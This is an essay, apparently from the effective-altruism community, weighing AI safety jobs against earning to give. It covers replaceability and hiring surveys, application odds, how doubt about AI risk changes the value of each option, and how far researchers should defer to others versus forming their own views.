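The engineer might also know of a less well-funded group that would do twice as much good with each extra dollar. Donating to that group would then do as much good as giving $150,000 to the first organisation, and the break-even point would fall from 85% to 70%. Taking a job that would otherwise stay empty would still do much more good than donating.

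### How far behind the runner-up is

80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulates hiring rounds with hundreds of randomly drawn applicants. It finds that whether the runner-up is almost as good as the winner depends on how unequal the applicants are.

If productivity follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between the best two applicants shrinks as more people apply and levels off at about 0.3 standard deviations. One standard deviation of productivity would have to be worth $250,000 a year for that gap to match the engineer's $75,000 donation.

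Income and academic citations are closer to a log-normal distribution, in which a few people are far ahead of the rest. Under this distribution, with the settings 80,000 Hours mainly used, the gap between the best two applicants grows as more people apply, because a larger pool is more likely to contain someone exceptional. So the top candidate for a very competitive job can still be hard to replace. But an organisation that hires ten people at once can easily replace the tenth, since the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants is only a twentieth of the gap between the best two.

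Real gaps are probably smaller than the log-normal model implies. People who would be terrible at a job rarely apply for it, and the most impressive people are looking for something more senior. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, even the best ways of assessing candidates predict performance only moderately well, so employers will sometimes rank the better worker second. When 80,000 Hours added random errors to the employer's judgement, the gaps shrank.

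80,000 Hours is very unsure which distribution is right, but suspects that the best people are far ahead in difficult, creative work such as academic research. If so, a top conceptual researcher may be harder to replace than an engineer who does fairly standard work. But employers also have the most trouble telling who is best in conceptual research, so they may not hire that person.

### What employers said their hires were worth

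In 2017, 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people, mostly leaders and staff of effective altruist organisations. It asked how much money would have made up for a typical recent hire being unavailable, to them or anyone else, for three years. *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports median answers of $1 million for a senior hire and $250,000 for a junior one. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports medians of $3 million and $450,000 for a similar question the next year. About 26 people answered that question, including staff of OpenAI, DeepMind and other groups working on AI, but also people who worked on animal welfare or global poverty.

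Spread over three years, $450,000 is $150,000 a year, twice the engineer's donation. But the people who ran the survey soon warned against using the figures to conclude, as a junior worker might, that almost any job at these organisations was better than earning to give.

The respondents were valuing colleagues who had already proved themselves. To replace one, they would have to search again, train someone new and find out whether that person could be trusted with important work. A new applicant has not yet been selected, trained or tested. In October 2018, the member of staff who wrote the question said in the comments on *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hires* that its framing was "probably a mistake". The question also asked about losing a worker rather than hiring a slightly worse runner-up.

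80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) gives further reasons for doubt. Most respondents seem to have thought about the question for only a couple of minutes. They could easily imagine losing a colleague, but not all the ways they might cope with the loss or use the money. Some organisations could also raise money whenever they needed it. The head of one might turn down $1 million to keep a colleague simply because the organisation couldn't do much with the extra money. That is a reason to donate elsewhere, but it doesn't show that taking a job there is better than donating.

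Respondents may also have forgotten how much of a manager's time a new worker takes up. When the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed a similar group in 2019, the time needed to manage and train new people was by far the most common constraint they mentioned besides money and talent. 80,000 Hours gives the example of three candidates who would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, each of whom would take up $100,000 worth of a manager's time. Subtracting that time leaves $50,000, $10,000 and nothing, so the first candidate is worth five times as much as the second, despite producing only 36% more.

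Counting the manager's time doesn't make the first candidate harder to replace, because the gap between the first two candidates is $40,000 either way. In the engineer's case, counting the same $100,000 would reduce the value of filling an otherwise empty post from $350,000 to $250,000.

One reader took this argument further in the comments on *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hires*. Suppose a new worker produces $1 million, but senior staff could have produced $950,000 in the time they spend on that worker. Hiring the worker then adds only $50,000, and someone who could donate more than that should donate instead. A defender of the survey replied that donations often pay for new staff, who also take up managers' time. The reader answered that donations can also pay for higher salaries, advertising or grants to other groups. The objection is strongest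 when the organisation would otherwise hire nobody, because if it is going to hire someone anyway, its managers will spend the time whether or not the engineer accepts.

The 2018 survey also included a question about how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add someone to the effective altruism community who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the research institute MIRI. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million, and the median for someone who could join an AI strategy team was $1.43 million. The middle 80% of answers ran from $350,000 to $8.2 million for technical research and from $190,000 to $10 million for strategy. These ranges overlap so much that the medians are poor evidence that either kind of work is more valuable. The figures also cover a new person's whole career, which is worth far more than a few years in one job.

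#### Newer figures

A later survey came closer to what an applicant needs to know. For Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, 25 people, mainly from organisations that support the effective altruism movement, said how much money would make up for hiring their second choice, or for leaving a post empty. The average answers were:

| | Junior post | Senior post |
|---|---|---|
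| To hire the second choice instead of the first | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| To leave the post empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

The first choice therefore adds only about a third as much when there is a runner-up as when the post would otherwise stay empty. The question didn't specify how long the person would stay, but if they stayed three years, the first choice would add about $30,000 a year in a junior post and $152,000 a year in a senior one. By these figures, donating $75,000 a year would add more than taking the average junior job but less than taking the average senior one.

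The figures are still very rough. Individual answers typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and a few high ones can pull up an average. Some respondents found the questions too difficult, and most of their organisations don't do AI safety research. An applicant with an offer can learn more by asking the employer what would happen if they declined. An employer has little reason to lie when saying "we'd hire the other finalist and be nearly as happy", but may be flattering the applicant by calling them irreplaceable. In that case, the applicant could also ask whether the organisation would leave the post empty.

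### The odds and cost of getting an offer

Most people choosing between a safety job and earning to give don't have an offer yet. In 2019, 80,000 Hours put the usual success rate for an application to an effective altruist organisation at under 10%, and sometimes well under. In 2026, about 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places on the MATS summer research fellowship, a success rate of about 5.5% (MATS, 2026).

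An earlier MATS applicant spent 22 hours applying and was rejected, according to *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025). The general form took 4 hours, applications to particular mentors took 13, and two tests took 5. If everyone spent that long and 5.5% succeeded, applicants would spend a combined 400 hours for each place. The true figure is lower because many people drop out or are rejected before the tests.

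To decide whether to apply, the engineer can multiply the job's advantage over donating by the chance of an offer. If the runner-up would do 80% as well, the job is better by $25,000 a year, or $75,000 over three years, so a 5% chance of an offer is worth $3,750. If the engineer could have freelanced at $100 an hour for the 22 hours it takes to apply and donated the pay, applying costs $2,200 and is only just worthwhile. If the post would otherwise stay empty, the job is better by $825,000 over three years, and even a 1 in 300 chance would justify applying. If the runner-up would do 90% as well, donating is better even with an offer, so the only reasons to apply are to practise and to learn more about the job.

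One application therefore takes a modest amount of time, but people usually need to make several. Someone with a 5% chance each time would still have a 36% chance of no offer after 20 attempts if the results were independent. In practice they are related, because someone who lacks what one employer wants will often lack what the next one wants too. *After one year of applying for EA jobs* describes one person's 20 applications up to early 2019, which took seven or eight weeks of full-time work and led to no offers. In *Applying to EA orgs?* (Farestvedt and Williamson, 2025), a recruiter who eventually got a job describes applying to 16 organisations and spending over 100 hours on the search, despite having already held four part-time jobs in the movement and served two years on a charity's board.

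The job search can also take up most of someone's working time. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Emily Marais (2026), a freelance web designer, reports spending six months redesigning websites for AI safety groups as a volunteer, taking courses and going to events, while treating paid work "like a side project". By June 2026, Marais had promising leads but no confirmed contract. If the engineer gave up a salary for six months to look for work, the lost donations would be $37,500. If the new job was worth $25,000 a year more than donating, it would take a year and a half to make up for them. For people who can apply while still employed, it is usually better to do so.

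80,000 Hours encourages people to apply for jobs they don't expect to get, because many underestimate themselves and the results are partly luck. It has also met people who were hired after almost not applying. But readers of *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hires* disagreed about how rejection affects applicants. One had learned a lot from the work tests and came away more motivated. Another thought that repeated rejection could drive good people out of the movement, and that the strongest applicants lose the most time because they get furthest before being turned down.

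### Skills and lower pay

A job can also make someone more useful later. In the Rethink Priorities survey, the typical respondent thought a new hire would do about five times as much good for the effective altruism community over a lifetime as in the job itself. If the first job makes the later work possible, a calculation that covers only the first few years leaves out most of the job's value.

Skills learned in the job favour taking it only if the engineer would learn more from it than the runner-up or be more likely to stay in AI safety. Suppose the job makes the engineer's later work worth $20,000 more a year for five years. That $100,000 is enough to reverse the result when the runner-up would do 90% as well, but the net gain is zero if the runner-up would have gained just as much and used it just as well. The engineer would also learn something by staying at the technology company,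 perhaps how to manage a large team, a skill that safety organisations need.

Accepting lower pay often replaces a donation rather than adding to it. Suppose the engineer earns $225,000 at the technology company, gives away $75,000 and keeps $150,000, ignoring tax. A safety job that pays $150,000 would leave them with the same amount to live on. The $75,000 pay cut is the money they would have donated, so adding it to the value of the job would count it twice.

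The engineer in effect donates the difference if they accept less than the organisation would have paid the runner-up. If they agree to $120,000, the organisation has $30,000 more to spend. With a runner-up who would do 90% as well, taking the job then adds $80,000, which is more than the $75,000 donation. Giving away some of the new salary works the same way. If the engineer donated 10% of a $150,000 salary, the job would tie with the donation when the runner-up would do 88% as well, rather than 85%, provided the runner-up wouldn't also have donated.

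A low salary can cost more than it saves if it makes the engineer leave sooner. In an illustration of hiring costs, 80,000 Hours supposes that finding a new person takes a month of senior staff time worth $100,000. At that price, one extra search would cancel more than three years of the $30,000 annual saving.

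## How doubt about the risk changes the value of each option

An engineer choosing between a safety job and a donation to the same organisation can ignore the probability of an AI catastrophe, because it affects both options equally. The probability matters to someone deciding whether to spend time or money on AI risk at all. But people who doubt the risk don't all think it is small, and their best option depends on the kind of doubt they have.

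### Three kinds of low confidence

Some people have studied the arguments and concluded that a catastrophe is unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mainly "superforecasters" with excellent records of predicting world events, gave 0.12%. Someone who has reached a figure like 0.12% after serious study should use it. They have little reason to keep their options open, because another month of reading probably won't change the figure much.

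Other people are undecided, perhaps because they have read equally persuasive arguments on both sides, or none. Their doubt often implies a substantial probability. Someone who thinks the concerned and sceptical groups are equally likely to be right should put the risk at about 10%, the average of the two groups' figures. For practical purposes, that is far closer to the concerned group's figure. Undecided people also gain the most from learning more before committing.

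A third group believes in the risk only because people they trust do. They might put it at 20% without being able to defend that figure. Trusting others is often sensible, but ten friends who all got their figure from the same researcher provide little more evidence than one. It also matters how the trusted people came to be worried. Their opinion is better evidence if they started with ordinary views and changed their minds after doing research than if their circle mostly attracted people who were already worried. Belief based on trust is enough for giving to a well-chosen fund, though it may limit how well someone can do certain jobs.

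Anyone borrowing a probability also has to choose whose. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives the answers of 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk in 2026. AI Impacts' *FAQ* discusses a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a panel of AI experts. Their median answers were:

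| Who answered | What they were estimating | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Something like human extinction from advanced AI | 5% |
| AI experts, May–June 2026 | An AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2% if AI progresses slowly to 2030, 10% if it progresses rapidly |

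The questions differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. A disaster that killed a fifth of humanity would count in the last row but not the first, unless the survivors also permanently lost control of their future.

Readers of the leaders' survey pointed out that people who don't find AI risk pressing rarely become AI safety leaders. One also complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their views and then given them influential memos to read. The organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos. The leaders' answers also ranged from 5% to 95%, so a person who adopts the 25% is relying on a selected group and ignoring a lot of disagreement within it. AI researchers in general are less likely to have been selected for their worry about AI risk, but many of them may have thought about the question much less.

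### What a lower probability changes

The value of a contribution to AI safety is roughly the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the share of that risk the contribution removes and by how bad the catastrophe would be. Someone who lowers their estimate of the probability from 20% to 1% should divide the value of every contribution by 20. Both percentages are invented for illustration.

| A year of | Value if the risk is 20% | Value if the risk is 1% |
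|---|---|---|
| Engineering for AI safety | 12 | 0.6 |
| Donations to AI safety | 10 | 0.5 |
| Conceptual research on AI risk | 8 | 0.4 |
| Donations to another cause | 1 | 1 |

Doubt about the risk doesn't change the order of the three AI options. A person who would reduce AI risk more by engineering than by donating if the probability of the risk were 20% would still do so if it were 1%, so doubt alone is no reason to fund AI safety work instead of doing it. Doubt does change how AI compares with the other cause, which becomes a better use of donations once the probability falls below 2%. The donor can then give to the other cause the next month, while the engineer and the researcher may need new jobs.

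This reasoning applies only if the doubt is about the probability of a catastrophe, not about how much the work helps. An engineer who thinks experiments on today's models reveal little about future ones should place less value on those experiments in particular. Someone could even be certain of disaster and think safety work is worthless. *List of arguments against working on AI safety* includes both the view that humanity's situation is already hopeless and the opposite view that AI will be safe by default.

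Research into how large the risk is may also become more valuable when people are unsure. If it showed convincingly that the risk was negligible, donors could move their money elsewhere. If it showed that the risk was substantial, many doubters would have a reason to help. Someone who is unsure and enjoys working through arguments could therefore research this question themselves.

### What it is worth to be able to switch

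Suppose the person who now puts the risk at 1% expects much better evidence next year. There is a 5% chance that it will raise their estimate to 20%, and otherwise the estimate will fall to zero. The average of these outcomes is still 1%. With the same invented values, a year of donations made after the evidence arrives would be worth:

| Donor | If the estimate rises to 20% | If it falls to zero | Expected value |
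|---|---|---|---|
| Committed to AI safety | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Committed to the other cause | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Able to choose after seeing the evidence | 10 | 1 | 1.45 |

The last figure is 5% of 10 plus 95% of 1. Being able to switch is therefore worth 0.45 units more than the better of the two commitments. The gain comes entirely from the chance of learning something. A person who has studied the subject for years and expects to stay at 1% should give to the other cause and would gain nothing from flexibility, even though their probability today is the same. If the evidence had only a 50% chance of arriving, flexibility would be worth half as much.

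In *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, MacAskill (2014) lists uncertainty among four reasons to consider a lucrative career over a charity job. But engineers can often switch causes too. Suppose a safety engineer could return to an ordinary technology job and donate to the other cause if the evidence went against AI risk. Their expected value would be 5% of 12 plus 95% of 1, or 1.55 units, slightly more than the flexible donor's. If changing jobs cost them a fifth of the year's donations, it would be 1.36.

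At 1%, though, the engineer produces 0.6 units a year in the safety job while waiting, whereas a donor to the other cause produces 1. But a donor who becomes convinced of the risk may not be able to get a safety job quickly. Conceptual researchers have fewer employers outside the field, though some could study other risks, such as pandemics.

People do use this flexibility. When Rethink Priorities surveyed effective altruists in 2019, 42% had changed their main cause since joining the movement. Most of them had left global poverty, and most had moved towards protecting the long-term future or reducing catastrophic risks. However, they may have been following their friends as much as the evidence. According to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, by far the best predictor of someone's priorities is how engaged they are with the movement.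 A donor who can switch easily might do so for a bad reason, so it would help to write down in advance what evidence would justify a change.

Donors can also split their money. If the person at 1% gave half to AI safety and half to the other cause, and couldn't change this later, they would produce 5.5 units if the risk turned out to be 20% and 0.5 if it turned out to be zero. The expected value is 0.75, which is worse than giving everything to the other cause. Splitting guarantees that some of the money does good, but it doesn't replace the ability to respond to evidence.

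### When a small chance still dominates

In the example, the other cause overtakes AI at 2% because AI donations are worth only 10 times as much at 20%. Someone who counts all the people who might live in future centuries could think AI donations are worth 10,000 times as much at 20%. They would then be worth 500 times as much at 1% and 50 times as much at 0.1%, so a very low probability wouldn't be enough to justify that person choosing another cause.

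*You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a safety researcher who was fairly sure that AI developers would solve the problem of aligning AI with human goals by default. Other people kept asking whether the researcher should carry on anyway because of the remaining 1%. The post accepts that 1% of something huge is still huge, but argues that people should notice when their top priority may have just become 100 times less important, and that their friends should let them act on it. The right response is to compare AI safety with other causes again, which may or may not change the answer.

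*Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* argues that the benefits of preventing near-term extinction would fade quickly, as the effects of ordinary charity do. If so, the multiplier is much smaller than 10,000, and a lower probability can again favour another cause.

Critics also have a more basic objection to letting huge stakes outweigh small probabilities. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet. The stranger is very unlikely to be telling the truth, but a large enough promise can still make paying look worthwhile. Almost everyone thinks paying would be a mistake, and critics suspect that people who work on AI risk are making the same mistake.

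*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that people in AI safety don't think the risk is tiny. When its author asked some of them how likely humanity was to go extinct in the next decade, they gave figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%. None of them gave a figure like 1 in a sextillion and then appealed to the vast number of future lives.

In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) objects that this reply uses the probability of catastrophe when it should use the probability that one's own action prevents it. Suppose God will flip a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to make it land on heaven in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the chance that paying the stranger prevents it is tiny. Thornley thinks the chance of making a difference is high enough in AI safety, partly because most people are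 only a few introductions away from a president or the head of an AI company.

As a rough illustration, if the risk is 20% and 2,000 people together remove a tenth of it, they reduce the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, or an average of 1 in 100,000 per person. If the risk is only 1%, the average is 1 in 2 million. The next person to join would probably achieve less than the average.

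*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests that nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging when the probability is at least 1 in a million, since people routinely guard against dangers that unlikely. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and a failure hardly ever causes a fatal crash. Pilots still practise for it, and passengers don't consider that a waste of time. The 1 in 2 million figure is below the post's threshold, but the post calls that threshold very conservative, so the figure is no reason to dismiss the work. A lower risk still makes the work proportionately less promising, so another cause may be a better choice.

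Whether an action meets the threshold also depends on how people divide it up. By the rough estimate in Thornley's post, crossing a British road once without looking carries a risk of serious injury of about 8 in a million, but someone who never looked would face a far higher risk over a lifetime. Similarly, a single hour of safety work almost certainly won't prevent a catastrophe, but thousands of careers might. One reader of the post argued that if many small actions together would change the risk substantially, it makes no sense to reject each of them for being small.

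A commenter on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* thought the quality of the evidence mattered more than the size of the number. Astronomers can base a one-in-a-trillion estimate on long observation of asteroids, whereas a made-up probability could easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude. The post's author replied that people should lower a poorly supported estimate and then take the result at face value. This seems right for AI, since a doubter can cut the 1 in 100,000 figure by a factor of 10 because the evidence is weak and still have a number to compare with other causes.

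Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that ignoring small probabilities altogether wouldn't defeat the case for working on the long-term future. The arguments Kosonen rejects include that existential risks are themselves too unlikely to count, and that too few future people remain once we ignore unlikely possibilities such as settling space.

### Putting numbers on a safety career

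In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026) tries to calculate how much good a new safety researcher would do. Hazem was a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania deciding between safety research and starting a business to earn money for charity.

Hazem's calculation starts with the probability of an AI catastrophe and assumes that each doubling of research effort removes a fixed share of the risk. Hazem then works out how much of the field's total research one beginner would produce before AGI arrives. A beginner's 3.6 working years count as only 1.7 years of an average researcher's work, because new researchers produce less. Hazem next subtracts the work that someone else would have done anyway.

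Hazem multiplies the remaining reduction in risk by the number of people at stake, about 90 billion. This number includes future generations, discounted for the chance that something other than AI would have ended humanity first. Hazem then converts the result into donations to GiveWell's recommended charities, after discounting those donations for the chance that AI will soon end poverty or kill the people they saved.

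The post's method is more useful than its answer. In May 2026, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out that Hazem had attributed a 0.75% risk of catastrophe to the group, when its 2022 estimate was 25%. Hazem had also cited a January 2026 forecast by the group that doesn't exist. Hazem had used an AI model to find sources, and now thinks other numbers are probably wrong too. Hazem endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions would imply.

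The calculation compares safety research with global health donations, so it can't show whether doing safety research is better than funding it. One reader took it as a reason to prefer research to AI safety donations, until another reader pointed this out.

The least certain input is how much research reduces the risk. Hazem found no measurement of this and assumed 5% per doubling. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives a pessimistic estimate that a researcher saves about one life per year of work, and a middle estimate of one life every five minutes. The first assumes a 1% chance that the field cuts the risk by 1%, and the second a 50% chance that it cuts it by 5%. This difference alone makes the second estimate 250 times higher. Someone who spends months refining their probability of catastrophe but only a minute guessing how much research reduces it would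 probably do better to study the effect of research.

Readers also noticed that the calculation left out the chance that safety research does harm. Hazem suggested including a 90% chance that each doubling of effort reduces the risk by 10%, and a 10% chance that it increases the risk by 10%. The expected reduction would then be 8%. If both chances were 50%, it would be zero.

### Doubt about whether the work helps or harms

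*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* argues that nobody knows whether the expected effect of this work is positive. Its author had spent two years working only on AI safety. One reason for doubt is that actions meant to shape the distant future can have large effects that nobody foresees. For example, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI millions of dollars early on, which may have increased the danger by helping to establish the company. Another reason is that the value of preventing extinction depends on moral views. If humanity survives and takes factory farming into space, someone who cares only about reducing suffering might think that preventing extinction made things worse.

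*When is AI safety research harmful?* describes another way the work could backfire. Suppose a company will release a system once the risk of catastrophe falls below 5%, although society would be better off waiting until the risk is much lower. If safety research lowers the risk from 8% to 4%, the company releases the system, and people face a 4% risk they would otherwise have avoided for the time being.

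Given these doubts, *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* recommends spreading effort across causes and moral views. It finds no clear winner among earning to give, working to make the effective altruism movement more effective, and specialising in one cause, but suggests earning to give for people who are very unsure which cause is best. Another argument it gives for earning to give is that if AI systems can soon do most intellectual work better than people, money to pay for those systems may achieve more than human labour. The author admits that wealth might have little influence by then, or that well-behaved AI systems might solve the problems without donors.

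The case for earning to give depends on where the money goes. Funding harmful safety research does the same harm as doing it, and the article's main example of a mistake, the OpenAI grant, was a donation. Donors can stop more easily than specialists, but they can't undo a grant. Doubt about whether safety work helps or harms is therefore a reason to earn to give mainly for people prepared to fund something else.

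Commenters pointed out a problem with the recommendation to diversify. AI safety may deserve a share of the effort if it is slightly more likely to help than harm, but someone who has no idea which is more likely has no reason to give it any. The author accepted that the second view was closer to their own, and leaned towards causes with quicker and more predictable effects. Another commenter replied that preventing extinction would be good for people alive now and the next few generations on a wide range of moral views, even if its effects over millions of years are unknowable. That is a good answer for anyone who gives those people substantial weight, although they still have to find work that reduces the risk.

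A different commenter doubted that individuals should diversify at all. Diversifying protects a large foundation from diminishing returns, but one person's career is too small for that to matter. Others defended diversification for individuals, arguing that people can't calculate an expected value when they don't know which moral view is right.

### Averaging other people's estimates

Someone who trusts both a worried friend and a sceptical one can be misled by averaging their views if the friends disagree about more than the probability of catastrophe. Richard Ngo (2022), in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, gives the example of applying to a university. One adviser thinks you will get in but regret going, and another thinks you would love it but have almost no chance of getting in. If you average their estimates of your chances separately from their estimates of how much you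 would like it, you get a fair chance of a fairly good result, so applying looks better than either adviser believes.

The same thing can happen with a safety project. Suppose the worried friend puts the risk at 40% but thinks the project would remove 0.1% of it, while the sceptic puts the risk at 1% but thinks the project would remove 10% of it. The first friend expects the project to lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points, and the second by 0.1. But if someone averages the two risks to 20.5% and the two effects to 5.05%, then multiplies the averages, they get a reduction of more than one percentage point, over 10 times what either friend expects.

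In this case, we can work out each friend's answer and then average the results, which gives 0.07 percentage points. Averaging is harder when the friends have different values or disagree about what to measure. Ngo suggests working out what to do under each view and combining the recommendations, for example by spending part of a budget according to each view. Ngo also worries that people who keep adopting each other's averages will end up with opinions that nobody has examined.

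Splitting working time between causes is harder than splitting donations, but a safety engineer who thinks sceptics of AI risk may be right could still give part of their salary to a malaria charity.

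## Which roles require a personal understanding of the risk

A donor can act on a friend's estimate of the risk by giving to a fund the friend recommends, but a researcher who has only that estimate still doesn't know what to investigate. Deference means acting on a claim because people one trusts believe it. The alternative is an inside view, which is one's own worked-out model of why the claim is true. Forecasters use "inside view" differently, to mean an intuitive guess that ignores how often similar events have happened.

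Hardly anyone has a complete inside view. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Nanda says he started with little more than the thought that intelligence is powerful and that smart people were worried. Later he worried more specifically that training could produce a system with a goal its developers didn't intend, and that such a system would have a reason to seek power. But he still took several steps in the argument on trust, including that AGI will arrive at all.

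In *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, Buck Shlegeris (2020) compares a person's case for working on AI safety to an unfinished proof. In Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, a mathematician can type "sorry" to make the program accept one step for now and check the rest. Shlegeris suggests marking the unproven steps in one's own case in the same way. One of these steps can be "Nick Bostrom says so", as long as the person knows they are relying on it and can tell what evidence would undermine it.

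### The exchange between Nanda and Shah

When Nanda was entering the field, people told him he needed an inside view. He took this to mean that before graduating he had to settle whether AI safety was a real problem and which research would help most, although experts disagreed about both. The pressure almost made him give up. Instead he took a year out for three internships, then joined Anthropic to study how models work internally, though he wasn't sure this was the best option. His views became clearer as he worked.

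Nanda concluded that someone can be a great engineer, research assistant or operations worker without an inside view. They can find a capable person they trust, explain their situation and do what that person thinks best. A PhD takes several years to give someone an inside view of one narrow topic, and Nanda thought that whether AGI threatens humanity's existence was a much harder question than most thesis topics. He also doubted that thinking for himself would make his beliefs more accurate than averaging the views of several smarter people who had thought about the problem for longer.

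In a later post, Nanda wrote that people often wildly overrate inside views. Rohin Shah, who now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the post had mostly left out the real reason to form one, which is to do better research. Deferring to experts may well be the best way to reach correct conclusions, but researchers are trying to learn things the experts don't know yet.

In Shah's example, Bob wants to enter the field and asks Alice, an expert, what to work on. Alice has a detailed picture of how AI could go wrong and what might prevent it, but she has to condense it into a few words. She says "probably robustness of neural networks". Robustness means roughly that a system keeps working in unfamiliar conditions. If Bob starts a robustness project straight away, he will probably improve some kind of robustness, but not the kind Alice meant, because he doesn't know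 the many constraints behind her answer.

Suppose Bob instead spends some time working out how robustness would reduce the risk, and ends up more convinced by impact regularisation, which discourages AI systems from causing large side effects. If he had to bet on who was right, he should bet on Alice, who has more experience. But he has to choose a project, and Shah gives him perhaps a 1% chance of valuable progress on robustness and a 50% chance on impact regularisation, which he understands better. Robustness would have to be 50 times as valuable to be the better choice, and Shah thinks it probably isn't.

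Shah then added that Bob could work on Alice's agenda if she is around to mentor him, which Shah thinks would probably do more good than either independent project. If, for illustration, her supervision raised his chance of useful progress on robustness from 1% to 40%, robustness would need to be only 1.25 times as valuable as impact regularisation. Bob can manage without Alice's understanding of the problem if he can ask her about it every day, but the field is short of senior researchers with time to answer.

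Nanda conceded that anyone who wants to lead alignment research needs an inside view, whether or not it turns out to be accurate, and agreed less strongly that research engineers benefit from one. He said he had undersold this. He had also been writing for people in policy, operations and community building, whom others were pushing to form views on technical questions.

Shah was surprised because he had assumed the advice was for researchers. He wanted people in less technical jobs to understand the arguments well enough to respond sensibly to new questions. One test he had considered was whether they could describe an experiment, in enough detail for a programmer to build it, in which an AI system pursues something useful for almost any goal, such as more resources.

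Nanda and Shah still disagree about how broad a researcher's view should be. Nanda thinks someone who studies the insides of models mainly needs a view on how to make progress in that field and how the field might affect the risk. Shah agrees for someone who has already chosen the field, but thinks a broader view helps in choosing one. Even so, he calls it a pretty reasonable strategy to defer to others when choosing a field and form a view only within it.

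Nanda recommends doing research and talking to people, while Shah says he formed his views by "locking myself in my room for months", reading and talking with other graduate students. Shah also points out that nobody can run experiments on AGI. Nanda guesses that perhaps 40% of people who try to form inside views find it as unhealthy as he did, but he isn't sure, because people who had the same trouble were especially likely to tell him.

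A personal understanding of the risk, or "inside view", matters little for an engineer on a well-supervised team but far more for someone planning independent research. Shah couldn't immediately think of anyone who had done great independent safety work without an inside view, and Nanda said he would give different advice to people planning such work.

### Ten researchers who disagree

A researcher can work from an inside view without being confident that it is right. Nanda imagines ten good AI safety researchers who all believe different things. A newcomer who respects them equally should give each a 10% chance of being right, but Nanda thinks the newcomer will achieve much more by picking one at random, fully adopting that person's views and working on their agenda.

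Researchers have reason to commit to one agenda because they achieve more by specialising. Suppose one of ten agendas is right, but a researcher can't tell which. A year on the right agenda produces 10 units of value, but a tenth of a year produces only 0.2, since a newcomer spends most of it learning the basics. Picking one agenda therefore produces 1 unit on average, while dividing the year among all ten produces 0.2. If a tenth of a year produced a tenth as much, the two plans would be equally good on average. Donors don't have to retrain to support a new agenda, so they have less reason to choose only one.

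It also matters whether newcomers choose independently. If ten of them each pick an agenda at random, with a 10% chance of picking the right one, there is a 65% chance that at least one does. If they all follow the most admired researcher, who is no more likely to be right, the chance is 10%. On average, one newcomer ends up on the right agenda either way, so spreading out helps only if the first person to work on an agenda adds more than the tenth, which is usually true.

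Copying can also make an idea look better supported than it is. In another of Nanda's examples, he works on something because Alice thinks it matters. Bob wouldn't be convinced by Alice alone, but he sees that both of them believe it and joins in. Charlie then sees three believers, although only Alice had a reason of her own. People call this an information cascade. To avoid contributing to one, Nanda distinguishes between what he believes based on his own reasoning and what he believes after taking other people's views into account.

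AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* reports Shah's extremely rough 2019 estimate of a 90% chance that advanced AI wouldn't cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from longtermists. He made this estimate before considering other researchers' opinions, so readers could combine it with those opinions without counting any of them twice.

### Staying motivated

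Nanda thinks the main problem with doing a job on trust is staying motivated. *Dangers of deference* (2022) adds that people who are going to defer anyway have little reason to learn anything new, so they stop looking. This could also make an engineer's work worse, because someone who has lost interest in the question may not notice when an experiment no longer helps answer it.

But people can be motivated without being convinced. Nanda took the job at Anthropic partly because the research excited him. An engineer might like difficult technical problems, or think that a 3% chance of catastrophe is reason enough to spend a career preventing it. They will learn more about whether their motivation lasts from a few months on a real project than from general advice.

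Enjoying the work is a poor way to choose a research direction. Shlegeris asked a safety researcher how a project would make powerful AI easier to align if it went as well as possible, and the researcher hadn't really thought about it. An engineer can leave that question to whoever set the research agenda, who does need an answer.

Nanda suggests spending an hour writing out the case that AI safety is the most important problem, then attacking every part that seems confusing or weak. He tries hard to think for himself, which keeps him motivated, but defers a lot to others on big decisions because he expects the result to be more accurate. He also gives people who find this too stressful permission to stop for a while.

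### How far to defer in each job

One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argues that how much people should defer to others depends on their role in the community as well as on who knows more. People who allocate money or staff need accurate beliefs, so they should adopt the views of anyone better informed. People looking for new ideas should try not to think like everyone else, since the usual approaches may be why the problem is still unsolved. Forecasters have to be especially careful about repeating other people's views, because many people will rely on their forecasts.

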